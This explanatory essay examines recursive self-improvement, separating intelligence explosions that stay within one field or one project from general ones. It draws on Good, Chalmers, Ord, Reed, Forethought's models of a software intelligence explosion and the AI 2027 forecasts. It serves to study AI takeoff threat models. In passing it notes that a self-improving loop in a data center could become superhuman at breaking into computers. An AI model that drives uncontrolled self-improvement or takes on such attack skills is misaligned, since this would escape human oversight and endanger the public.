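# Recursive self-improvement and the difference between a local and a general intelligence explosion

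## What recursive self-improvement means, and two meanings of "local"

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) builds a better version of itself, or a better successor, and the gain makes the next round of improvement more effective. An intelligence explosion is a rapid and large rise in AI ability driven by such a process. The usual starting point for both ideas is an argument by the statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument itself takes only a few lines:

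1. People build a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design machines better than itself.
4. Each of those is a better designer again, and step 3 repeats.
5. Machine intelligence therefore rises explosively and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good did not write out step 4, but went straight from "even better machines" to an explosion that would "unquestionably" follow. However, a machine that is better than its maker can still fail to produce a successor that improves on it by as much, because each new design may be harder to find than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing assumption. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives it as the proportionality thesis, which is that an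 increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. How fast the loop runs depends on the growth equations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that the most extreme kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) sketched the same idea three years before his famous paper. Good proposed starting with a machine that had only a small lizard's potential for intelligence. One with a baby's potential would cost many times as much, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more again. People would then educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. By "explosive" he meant progress far faster than in any science before, with medicine among the fields that would make "giant strides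 every month". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the machines would only be very useful for looking things up, though he thought this unlikely.

In both versions the explosion reaches every field. In the 1965 version this is because step 1 assumes a machine that already beats people at everything. Steps 2 to 4 use only one of its skills, designing machines. That leaves open what would happen with a machine that could design machines but do little else, or one that was very good at some other task but could not design machines. The difference between a local and a general explosion starts with these two cases.

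### Getting better, building a successor, getting better at improving

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs score well. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model tries things and receives a reward for good results, which makes the behavior that earned the reward more frequent. A reward is verifiable if a program can check the result automatically, as with a won game, a passed software test or a valid proof. Compute is the amount of computation available for training AI systems, running them and doing experiments. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

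A chess program that plays millions of games against itself and trains on the results improves without human help, much as AlphaGo Zero did at the board game Go. Scientific American writes that such self-improving computers already exist, "at least in narrow domains". The program gets better at chess, but the procedure that picks the games and turns wins into adjustments does not change.

A program that lays out circuits for a faster computer chip contributes to every model that later trains on that chip. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, counts AI-assisted hardware design among the weak improvement loops that are arguably already running. But if the new chips do nothing to improve chip layout itself, the gain occurs once and does not compound. Even full automation would not guarantee continued improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds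 itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Yet an AI could build a successor entirely alone that was better at everything except building successors, and the improvement would then stop with that successor.

Recursion in the full sense needs a system that, in Yampolskiy's phrase, "gets better at getting better". *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes this exact by splitting a system into a learner and an improver, written φ. The improver comprises the parts that select experience, construct feedback, produce updates and decide which changes to keep. Write L for the learner. In ordinary self-improvement the same improver acts every time:

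L₁ = φ(L₀), L₂ = φ(L₁), and so on.

In the recursive case, a revision operation R also produces a new improver, φ₁ = R(φ₀), and the second round becomes L₂ = φ₁(L₁). The improver itself has to get better. Whether a component belongs to the learner or the improver depends on what it does in the system, so the same kind of code or memory may be part of the learner in one design and the improver in another.

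Running a program on itself does not guarantee this. Yampolskiy's example is a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more (the figures are illustrative). The gains stop because the program performs the same optimizations faster but has not found any new ones. Buying more memory also fails his test, though engineering a faster type of memory would pass. In 2015 he knew of no working software that met the standard. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which adopts his classification, still finds no deployed system that convincingly meets it.

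Yampolskiy also builds a prediction into the term, that a truly recursive system would in theory not face diminishing returns. This seems better left out of the definition, because a loop can feed its gains back into the improver and still slow down if further progress gets harder faster than the improver gets better. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "recursive criticality" for the condition at which a small gain in AI research ability generates enough extra research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty. On that account, a recursive loop may exist for years without an explosion.

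Current usage is much looser. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that people who build software agents (AI systems that act through tools, step by step) now apply "recursive self-improvement" to loops that rewrite prompts, tools and stored notes without changing the underlying model. It cites a scale of five levels, from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process, and claims only the first three for its own system. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external standard. In their contrasting category, open-ended recursion, there is no such standard, and the system changes the criteria or machinery of improvement as well as itself. This requirement is stricter than Yampolskiy's. For example, a system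 that kept finding better ways to train chess programs, but always judged them by games won, would be improving its ability to improve against a fixed standard.

### What the "self" is

The "self" in recursive self-improvement can be a single program that edits its own code, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known "seed AI". It can also be a model that trains its successor, or a whole laboratory of people and machines that produces one generation of AI after another. Yampolskiy pointed out that if most of the source code changes between generations, it is hard to say what has improved itself. He suggested reading the initials RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement" instead. Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process refers back to itself.

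They also distinguish different ways one generation of AI can improve the next. It may pass on better code and designs. It may pass on data, as when a model's worked-out answers become training material for its successor while the design stays fixed. Or the gain may come from division of labor, if a group of specialized AI systems frees up resources and reinvests them in further specialization. An account limited to programs that rewrite their own source code would leave out the last two.

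A laboratory where scientists work with AI is hard to classify. Yampolskiy counts teams of scientists and AI programs as "indirect" recursive improvement, but is unsure because the scientists themselves remain unenhanced. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats the whole AI-assisted research system as the thing that improves. This is more practical for studying companies, since a laboratory's work speeds up whether the AI replaces a researcher or makes one faster. But it also makes recursion easy to claim, since programmers have used software tools to write better software tools for decades. The important question is then how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

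### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI is capable in one or a few fields, such as chess or chip layout, while a general AI could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, each surpass people in only one field, so Genewein and colleagues do not call either a superintelligence. They define human-level general AI as roughly matching the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks.

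There is a lot of room between the two. As a formal measure, the same authors point to the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, weighted toward simpler ones. Nobody can run that test in full, but it makes generality a matter of degree. They also expect the first human-level general AI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models are already superhuman at many tasks and lack only breadth.

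As Yampolskiy points out, improvement is harder to judge in a general system than in a narrow one. Engineers can judge an algorithm for one task by its speed or error rate, but a new version of a general system may get better in one area and worse in another. A narrow system, however, can reach a point where it can't improve any further. Computer scientists have solved checkers, for example, so an intelligence explosion confined to that game would have to stop at perfect play.

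### Local by field and local by place

An explosion can be local in two ways. It is local by field if it stays within one kind of task, whoever owns the systems. It is local by place if it happens inside one system, project or company while the rest of the world lags behind. The opposite of the first is a global explosion, one that reaches nearly all fields of intellectual work. For the opposite of the second, "worldwide" is a clearer word. The two are independent, as four imagined cases show:

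| | Inside one project | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| **One field** | One company's chip-layout system keeps improving its own methods until no rival can match its chips. It can do nothing else. | Mathematicians everywhere share theorem-proving programs that help to build better ones. Mathematics changes within a year, and medicine and law carry on as before. |
| **Nearly all fields** | A secret project's AI builds successors that overtake people at almost everything, while everyone else still uses last year's models. | Thousands of firms sell one another better AI, and every kind of intellectual work speeds up together. |

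Evidence about where an intelligence explosion happens can easily be mistaken for evidence about which fields it covers, and vice versa. A company's large lead over its rivals is evidence about place, but that lead might be entirely in software. If skill at proving theorems helps with biology, that is evidence about fields, but the skill might be on sale to anyone. In 1962 Good assumed the explosion would be broad, but he did worry about where it would happen. He thought it desirable to eventually have only one such machine, under the United Nations. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would probably decide to connect themselves. He added that if they communicated closely enough, whether to count them as one machine or several would depend only on how people defined a machine.

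"Local singularity" and "global singularity" are less helpful terms. They have no settled origin, and their usage varies, partly because "singularity" itself has no settled meaning. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word its best-known sense in 1993 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which credits Good with having "captured the essence of the runaway". The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) summarizes the singularity as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, too fast for people to predict or control. The article responds to a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the singularity was already here.

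In mathematics, a singularity is a point in time at which a quantity in a model grows without limit. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use the word for any very rapid rise, even one that never reaches such a point. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machines exceed human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which their intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. This distinction concerns how far intelligence rises and leaves open how many fields or projects share in the rise.

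## The view that a narrow system explodes only in its own field

A system that designs chess programs might write a program, play it against the previous one for a few thousand games, and keep whichever wins more. The loop becomes recursive if the system also rewrites its own design methods and keeps a rewrite when the resulting programs win more games. An early rewrite might give the programs a better way to search through positions, and a later one might improve how the system looks for search methods. Each program beats the last, and for a while the gains grow. Eventually the programs play almost perfectly, and no rewrite can produce noticeably more wins. The system then can't tell a good rewrite from a useless one, so progress stops.

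None of these programs can write a contract, and neither can the system that designed them, because the tests never involved contracts. Whether a rewrite survived depended only on whether it won games, not on whether it helped or hurt legal drafting. The speed of the loop makes no difference, since a thousand rounds lead to superb chess whether they take an afternoon or a century.

A general designer, which can write a program for any task that comes with a score, can run the same loop. Perfect play stopped the chess designer, but the general designer can move on from chess to chip layout or protein shapes and use its improved search methods there. It can also make program design the task and score each new version of itself by how well that version designs programs across many fields, so a version that had improved only at chess would score badly. It can get better at writing contracts too,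 but only if it has some way to tell a good contract from a bad one.

On this view, a narrow system that improves itself can transform only its own field, and a global explosion needs a general AI. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* suggests that narrow systems lack the flexible reasoning that lets people apply what they learn in one field to others.

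### What a local loop needs

Even a local explosion is hard to achieve. It needs a task whose results can be checked and enough room for improvement. The improver's own skill must also be part of the field it improves. Otherwise, progress in the field does not make the improver better, and the gains do not compound.

A chess program has a perfect test of its play, because the rules determine who won, and it has room to improve until it plays almost perfectly. But it is skilled at playing chess, not at writing chess programs, so it can help its successor only as a harder opponent to practice against. In the imagined example, the system that could improve itself was the designer, whose field was the design of chess programs.

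A system that designs chips can use a simulator to estimate how fast a layout will run and how much power it will use, although only a manufactured chip can confirm the estimates. Chips can still improve a great deal before they reach physical limits. However, better chips improve only part of the system's own skill at design. If it runs on the chips it designs, each new chip lets it finish the next design sooner. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this kind of loop a speed explosion. He treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion and does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. A faster system can try more layouts in a day, but it still uses the same methods.

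A coding system comes closest to meeting all the requirements. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) points out that AI systems are software, which consists of code. A system that writes better code can therefore rewrite the programs that train and run it, and its successor benefits from the improvements. It can check its work where good tests exist. But coding skill is only part of what a successor needs, because a model's abilities also depend on its training data and the available compute.

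The coding system is also the strongest challenge to the view that narrow loops stay narrow. Almost every field uses software, so coding is a narrow skill with very broad uses. Even the chess designer would need to know a good deal about programming in general to keep rewriting its own methods. Perhaps any system that can keep improving itself is already fairly broad. A defender of the view can answer that knowing how to program is different from knowing what a good contract looks like, and that the loop needs a way to check its results in each new field it enters.

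Some evidence suggests that the check matters this much. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields. Of these loops, 53 were in fields where practical work can be checked by automatic tests, simulation or reproducing a known result. The exceptions were one loop in robotic manipulation and one in law, which only classified charges. Eight fields still had no loops after the count rose from 22 loops to 55 in August 2026.

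Tan and colleagues found that models score between about 68 and 81 on knowledge tests in economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy. These scores are similar to those in fields where loops work, which suggests that weaker ability does not explain why these subjects lack loops. Robotic manipulation has a loop even though models score only 13 there. Among the 17 fields with suitable data, the type of check still predicted the number of loops after controlling for ability (a partial correlation of −0.67). Ability predicted it less clearly after controlling for the type of check (0.45, not statistically significant). The sample is small, and researchers naturally build loops where checking takes little effort, so the count is better evidence of where loops are easy to build than of where they are impossible. Chen and colleagues' survey similarly reports that self-training works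 for code and mathematics and degrades where nothing can check the answers.

### Where generality enters the classic argument

Good's inference uses only skill at machine design. Suppose the first machine surpasses everyone at that but is hopeless at everything else. It can still design a better designer, which can design a better one again, so there is still an explosion in machine design. But it no longer follows that human intelligence is left behind in general.

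One could object that machine design is not a narrow skill. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. If he was right, a machine that was hopeless at everything except design could not build even the first improved machine, because design requires a lot of other knowledge. This objection preserves the inference from skill at machine design to a general intelligence explosion, but only by assuming that the starting machine is already general.

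Chalmers's version is more careful. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each step assumes that no "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop, keep systems from using their abilities. Step 3 depends on the proportionality thesis, which links design ability to intelligence. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis might fail, in which the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Even an endless series of these generations would add only about 21% in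 total.

This argument assumes that intelligence is one quantity, comparable across all systems. More of it is supposed to make a system a better designer and also to bring scientific, social and other abilities, which is why we care about it. Among people, scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Chalmers points out that the same correlations need not hold in machines.

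He therefore restates the argument without intelligence. Let G be some ability, such as programming, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. G is self-amplifying if we can build something with more G than we have, and if raising G by some factor always raises G′ by at least that factor. Write AI₀ for us, AI₁ for the first such system, and δ for the ratio of its G to ours. Then AI₁ can build a system with at least δ times its own G, and so on:

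G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀)

So G explodes, but it doesn't yet follow that any other ability H, such as writing contracts, improves. For that, Chalmers needs a separate premise, that for every level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it.

A local explosion differs from a global one in that G is self-amplifying but most other abilities do not improve with it. For example, if G is skill at designing chess programs, no amount of that skill guarantees that the system can write a decent contract. Chalmers calls such failures "correlation obstacles", and he gives the example of an explosion in programming ability that does not help with scientific or social problems. He also says that an explosion among deliberately limited AI systems would be "correspondingly limited", although he was thinking mainly of systems without goals of their own.

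Chalmers does not think the obstacles will be decisive, and suspects that enough abilities will increase with G to make any explosion interesting. His best reason is that G only has to raise a system's ability to build other systems that have H, not H in the system itself. For example, a designer that cannot write a contract might still build a system that can. That seems right for a designer of AI systems in general but wrong for a designer of chess programs, so the argument depends heavily on how broad the design skill is.

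In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that no commentator had focused on it. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose we teach someone to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, this "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect that explosion, even though the improver's skill is within its own field. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better. A local self-improvement loop in any field can fail for the same reason.

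### Narrow measures that go to infinity

Any claim about an explosion needs to specify which quantity is growing. *Against the singularity hypothesis* takes it to be the general intelligence of artificial agents, and adds that its accelerating growth must bring a break in human history. There is no agreed way to measure general intelligence, so people plot something narrower. Toby Ord shows how misleading this can be in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

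His example is reliability. An AI that succeeds 90% of the time fails once in 10 tries on average. At 99% it fails once in 100 tries, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. If B is the success rate, the average number of tries per failure is

A = 1 / (1 − B)

Each of these steps multiplies A by ten, while B rises by 9 percentage points and then by 0.9. If A goes to infinity on some particular date, that is a mathematical singularity in A, but it means only that the success rate has reached 100% on one kind of task. This is possible, and the AI need not have become any better at anything else.

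Some measures of progress always agree on whether growth is unbounded. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are essentially the logarithm of a measure of strength based on the odds of winning. The same progress can look like a straight line in Elo and an exponential in strength, but if one grows without limit, so does the other. Ord calls such measures "similar". Two measures may not be similar if A tracks open-ended progress in one field and B covers many fields. A can then go to infinity while B stays finite, and the date of the singularity is just the date when the problems in A's field are effectively solved. The chess designer's programs might go longer and longer between mistakes while its score on contracts stayed at zero.

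The research group METR tracks AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Ord argues that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in the test. The AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. He also argues that much recent progress has relied on verifiable rewards, and that performance may level off in fields without them, even with unlimited effective compute.

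Ord has shown that an explosion in a narrow measure does not imply one in a broad measure, but he neither shows nor claims that a broad explosion won't follow. He also doubts that self-improvement would make the time a system runs between failures infinite, because running longer without failing does little to speed up the next round of improvement.

### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

Chess is an easy case, since hardly anyone expects a chess program to take over legal work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) extends the argument to AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed considers AI systems that fully automate AI research inside a data center with little contact with the rest of the economy. He expects their benchmark scores to rise sharply, but doesn't expect them to learn how to cure Alzheimer's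 disease or run a large company. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practice, and that most skills need practice on problems that only the outside world supplies.

He thinks code is unusual because its written record is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job. He compares training a model on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also points to how uneven AI abilities are. Models can beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being close to practicing law, and one company that builds training environments describes an engineer spending a week fixing a single observed failure. This is good evidence about how AI companies were working in May 2026, but weaker evidence about what automated researchers would do, since finding a less laborious method would be part of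 their job. Reed replies that nobody has explained why the unevenness should end once AI research is automated.

Reed considers three ways around the problem. One is better sample efficiency, which means learning more from the same data. He answers that for most tasks the relevant data does not exist, and that greater efficiency doesn't help if there is nothing to learn from. The last point is true, but some relevant data does exist. Law libraries hold many actual contracts, along with court decisions about some that went wrong, and Reed makes an exception for some legal work. A very efficient learner might also need only a few real attempts at each new task. It would still have to work outside the data center, but perhaps not for long.

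A system might also try to improve by practicing in simulation. Reed's first objection is that it cannot tell whether simulated practice has improved a real skill unless it can test the real skill. Software is supposed to be easy to check, yet he notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. His second objection, drawn from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, is that people reveal what they want only through their choices, so some of the data does not exist until a product reaches a market.

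These answers are convincing for business, politics and negotiation, where success depends on how other people react. They are much less convincing where known physical laws determine the outcome, which can therefore be simulated. Tan and colleagues count simulation among the stronger kinds of check. The point about markets also doesn't explain why a data center could not cure Alzheimer's disease. A cure requires knowledge of the disease that is still missing, and a company could look for that knowledge in a few laboratories without selling AI to the whole economy.

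The last way around is continual learning, where a system keeps learning while people use it. Automated researchers might invent an excellent learning method in the data center, then let a system that uses it learn everything else on the job. Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. This is his weakest answer, because researchers can, for example, train a model without any chess and then measure how quickly it learns the game. They can repeat this with other games, programming languages, branches of mathematics and old data sets with known outcomes. These tests are certainly varied enough to start comparing methods, but whether a method that does well on all of them would also help a system learn to negotiate quickly depends on how far skills transfer between fields.

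A reader's comment under the essay raises two further doubts. Models sometimes begin to generalize suddenly after long training, an effect called grokking, so their breadth may not grow in step with their data. And some industries, perhaps online software, might provide a lot of practice cheaply. Reed accepts that an AI company could build its own factories and record the workers, although he thinks this would be slow and expensive. He admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

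Reed's argument therefore works best against an explosion that reaches every field without leaving the data center, and less well against one that starts there and then needs a short period of practice outside. It also does not support his suggestion that AI policy's attention to automated research inside companies may be misplaced, because some dangerous skills are easy to practice in a data center. A program can check whether an attack on a test network succeeded, so even a loop that never reached medicine or management could become superhuman at breaking into computers.

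## The view that skill at AI research alone is enough

Skill at AI research can carry over to other fields in a way that skill at chess can't, because AI research produces AI systems, and an AI system can in principle be good at anything. Suppose a system is superhuman at AI research and mediocre at everything else. It can't diagnose a patient, but it might build a successor that can. Its own ignorance of medicine then wouldn't matter much, and an intelligence explosion that began in one field would become general.

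Chalmers relied on the same idea when he pointed out that a designer only has to build systems with some ability, and doesn't need the ability itself. The current version of the argument describes how this could happen inside an AI company:

1. AI becomes able to do all the work of the company's researchers.
2. The company runs a very large number of copies at once.
3. The copies find better algorithms and training methods.
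4. The same chips can then run more copies, or better ones, and these find further improvements.
5. The company turns the resulting systems to other fields.

Steps 1 to 4 could happen without any system learning medicine. The loop extends beyond AI research only at step 5, which has received much less attention than the other steps.

### More researchers on the same chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the first four steps in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI could replace any remote research worker at an AI company while the stock of chips stayed fixed. All further progress would have to come from software, which includes a model's design, its training methods and data, and the prompts and tools that people add to the finished model. If progress still kept accelerating, the result would be a software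 intelligence explosion.

Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so the chips that train a leading model can afterwards run many copies of it. In March 2025 the number was probably hundreds of thousands, and Forethought expected it to reach many millions within a few years. But each copy may do much less work than a human researcher. If the first systems have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. The compute needed to match an expert would fall as software became more efficient. Forethought estimated that efficiency was already doubling about every six months, and the extra AI researchers might shorten that to a month or two.

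Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. The table shows what happens if each further doubling takes either three times or one and a half times as many papers as the last.

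| AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Time | Papers needed (×1.5) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

With tripling, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and progress fizzles. In the other case each takes three quarters as long as the last, and the total time is

2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

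In the model, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, which is a mathematical singularity. Real systems would run into physical limits first. Progress keeps a steady pace if the number of papers needed doubles each time, because the number of researchers doubles too. It speeds up if the number of papers grows more slowly than that, and slows down if it grows faster. Forethought's best-guess range for real AI research, which allows for a fixed supply of chips for experiments, includes both speeding up and slowing down.

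In this model, the number of researchers grows but their abilities stay the same. That is a reasonable simplification for studying speed, but it leaves out what step 5 needs. Making a million copies of a system that cannot practice medicine does not give any of them that ability. To reach new fields, software progress has to give models new abilities as well as reduce the compute needed for existing ones.

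Forethought thinks that new abilities have been the more important kind of progress, and that developers usually prefer to use gains in training efficiency to build more capable models. GPT-3, for example, was basically a larger version of GPT-2, but GPT-2 produced mostly incoherent text, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation, write working code, translate and compose poetry. This supports step 5, because one general improvement brought several abilities at once. But the internet already held plenty of code, translations and poems for the model to learn from. It is less clear that the same would happen in a field with few examples.

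There is probably a lot of room for improvement. Humans are presumably just the first animals clever enough to do science, and there is no particular reason to think they are near the limit. Eth and Davidson also expect that training the first fully automated researchers will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. They still conclude only that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if chips stay fixed and nobody intervenes.

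### From software to chips and factories

Software is one of three feedback loops that Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought. The others are chip technology, where AI designs better chips, and chip production, where AI and robots build more chip factories.

The software loop has the shortest delay. A company can start using a better prompt or tool the same day, but a new model needs a training run, and the largest runs have taken months. Forethought answers that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. If training became 30 times more efficient, the company could complete a two-month run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for building a larger model.

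A better chip design takes longer to have any effect, typically many months, because a factory has to make the chips in large numbers before anyone can train on them. This is why Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, concentrate on software. New factories take years to build. Robots might eventually shorten this, though building the robots would also take time.

The slower loops could keep an explosion going after the software ideas ran out, but they require much more than AI research. Designing chips takes physics and materials science, and expanding production takes mining, construction, power and robotics. These loops would extend the explosion into the physical economy only if the systems were already good at this work or people did it for them. So they are not a way for a system that knows only AI research to gain its first skills in other fields.

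### The order of events in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, presents the argument as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. AI first automates coding, then the rest of AI research, and becomes superintelligent about a year after it automates coding. In 2028, robots build more robots in an "industrial explosion". Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026) that the team tried to get the main points right and knew that many of the details were individually unlikely. The scenario's year was close to the one the team considered most likely, but the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved somewhat later by publication.

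*Takeoff Forecast*, the quantitative supplement to the scenario, assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not increase afterwards. The speed-up in the table is how much faster software progress is with AI than with people working alone.

| Stage | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Median forecast | Speed-up | Time people alone would need to reach the next stage |
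|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | Assumed | 5× | 4 years (with a 15% chance of none) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best AI researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25× | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250× | 95 years |
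| General superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best person | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000× | |

The forecast for each stage combines the last two columns. For example, people might need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, but with a speed-up that rises from 25-fold to 250-fold, the median forecast is about four months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about a hundred times faster but research only five times faster, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Interpreting results and choosing experiments are part of what they call research taste, which a superhuman AI researcher would also automate. OpenBrain, the fictional company in their scenario, could then run about 200,000 copies of that researcher on 5% of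 its chips.

These speed-ups are educated guesses. For the superhuman AI researcher, one method gave 417, which the forecasters thought was too high, and two others gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. Part of the estimate comes from asking eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would progress if everyone were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The middle answer was 6.25 times. This sample was small and made up of friends, and the forecasters later added a warning that the whole forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

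### The forecasts of November 2026

The group's forecasts have since moved later, then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, mainly because the earlier model had overestimated how much partly automated research speeds itself up. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers. By August, the medians in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

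In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given only even odds that one would arrive before 2029.

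The biggest single reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, their most aggressive forecast put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. The scenario had previously looked too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%.

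They checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if it keeps only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date if they must also match a smaller speed-up in May. These results are fairly close together, but several depend on evidence from one company, so they could share errors.

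All this is about the speed of AI research, so it makes steps 1 to 4 look nearer but is much weaker evidence about step 5. To get from research ability to general ability, AI Futures Project has used a translation in its model that it describes as "very rough". Its forecast of when AI will beat experts at virtually all tasks is therefore less secure than its forecast about AI research, even where the two dates are only months apart.

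### From AI research to fields with little data

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that extending superintelligence from AI research to every other cognitive task is about half as big a jump as going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. They reason that many of the skills "will transfer to other domains", especially if the systems train on tasks designed to teach general skills. This estimate is a judgment and isn't based on an experiment. Their median estimate is that people alone would need 95 years to complete the whole last stage, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million years.

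At 250 to 2,000 times the normal rate, the 95 years would shrink to about two months, but that is the rate for software research. If just one of those years were spent waiting for something outside the data center, such as the results of a drug trial, faster thinking would not shorten that wait. The last stage would then take more than a year, even if everything else went as fast as the forecast assumes.

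Automated researchers might find a way to avoid the wait. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue elsewhere in the forecast that a slow part of research need not hold back overall progress, because better researchers can choose more informative experiments. They also imagine a training task in which a model whose knowledge stops six months ago has to predict the most promising research breakthroughs since then. Similarly, a company could give a model patients' records up to some date, ask it to predict what happened next, and check the answers immediately, even though the patients took years to get better or worse. But old records can't show what would have happened under a treatment that nobody tried, and some fields keep hardly any records.

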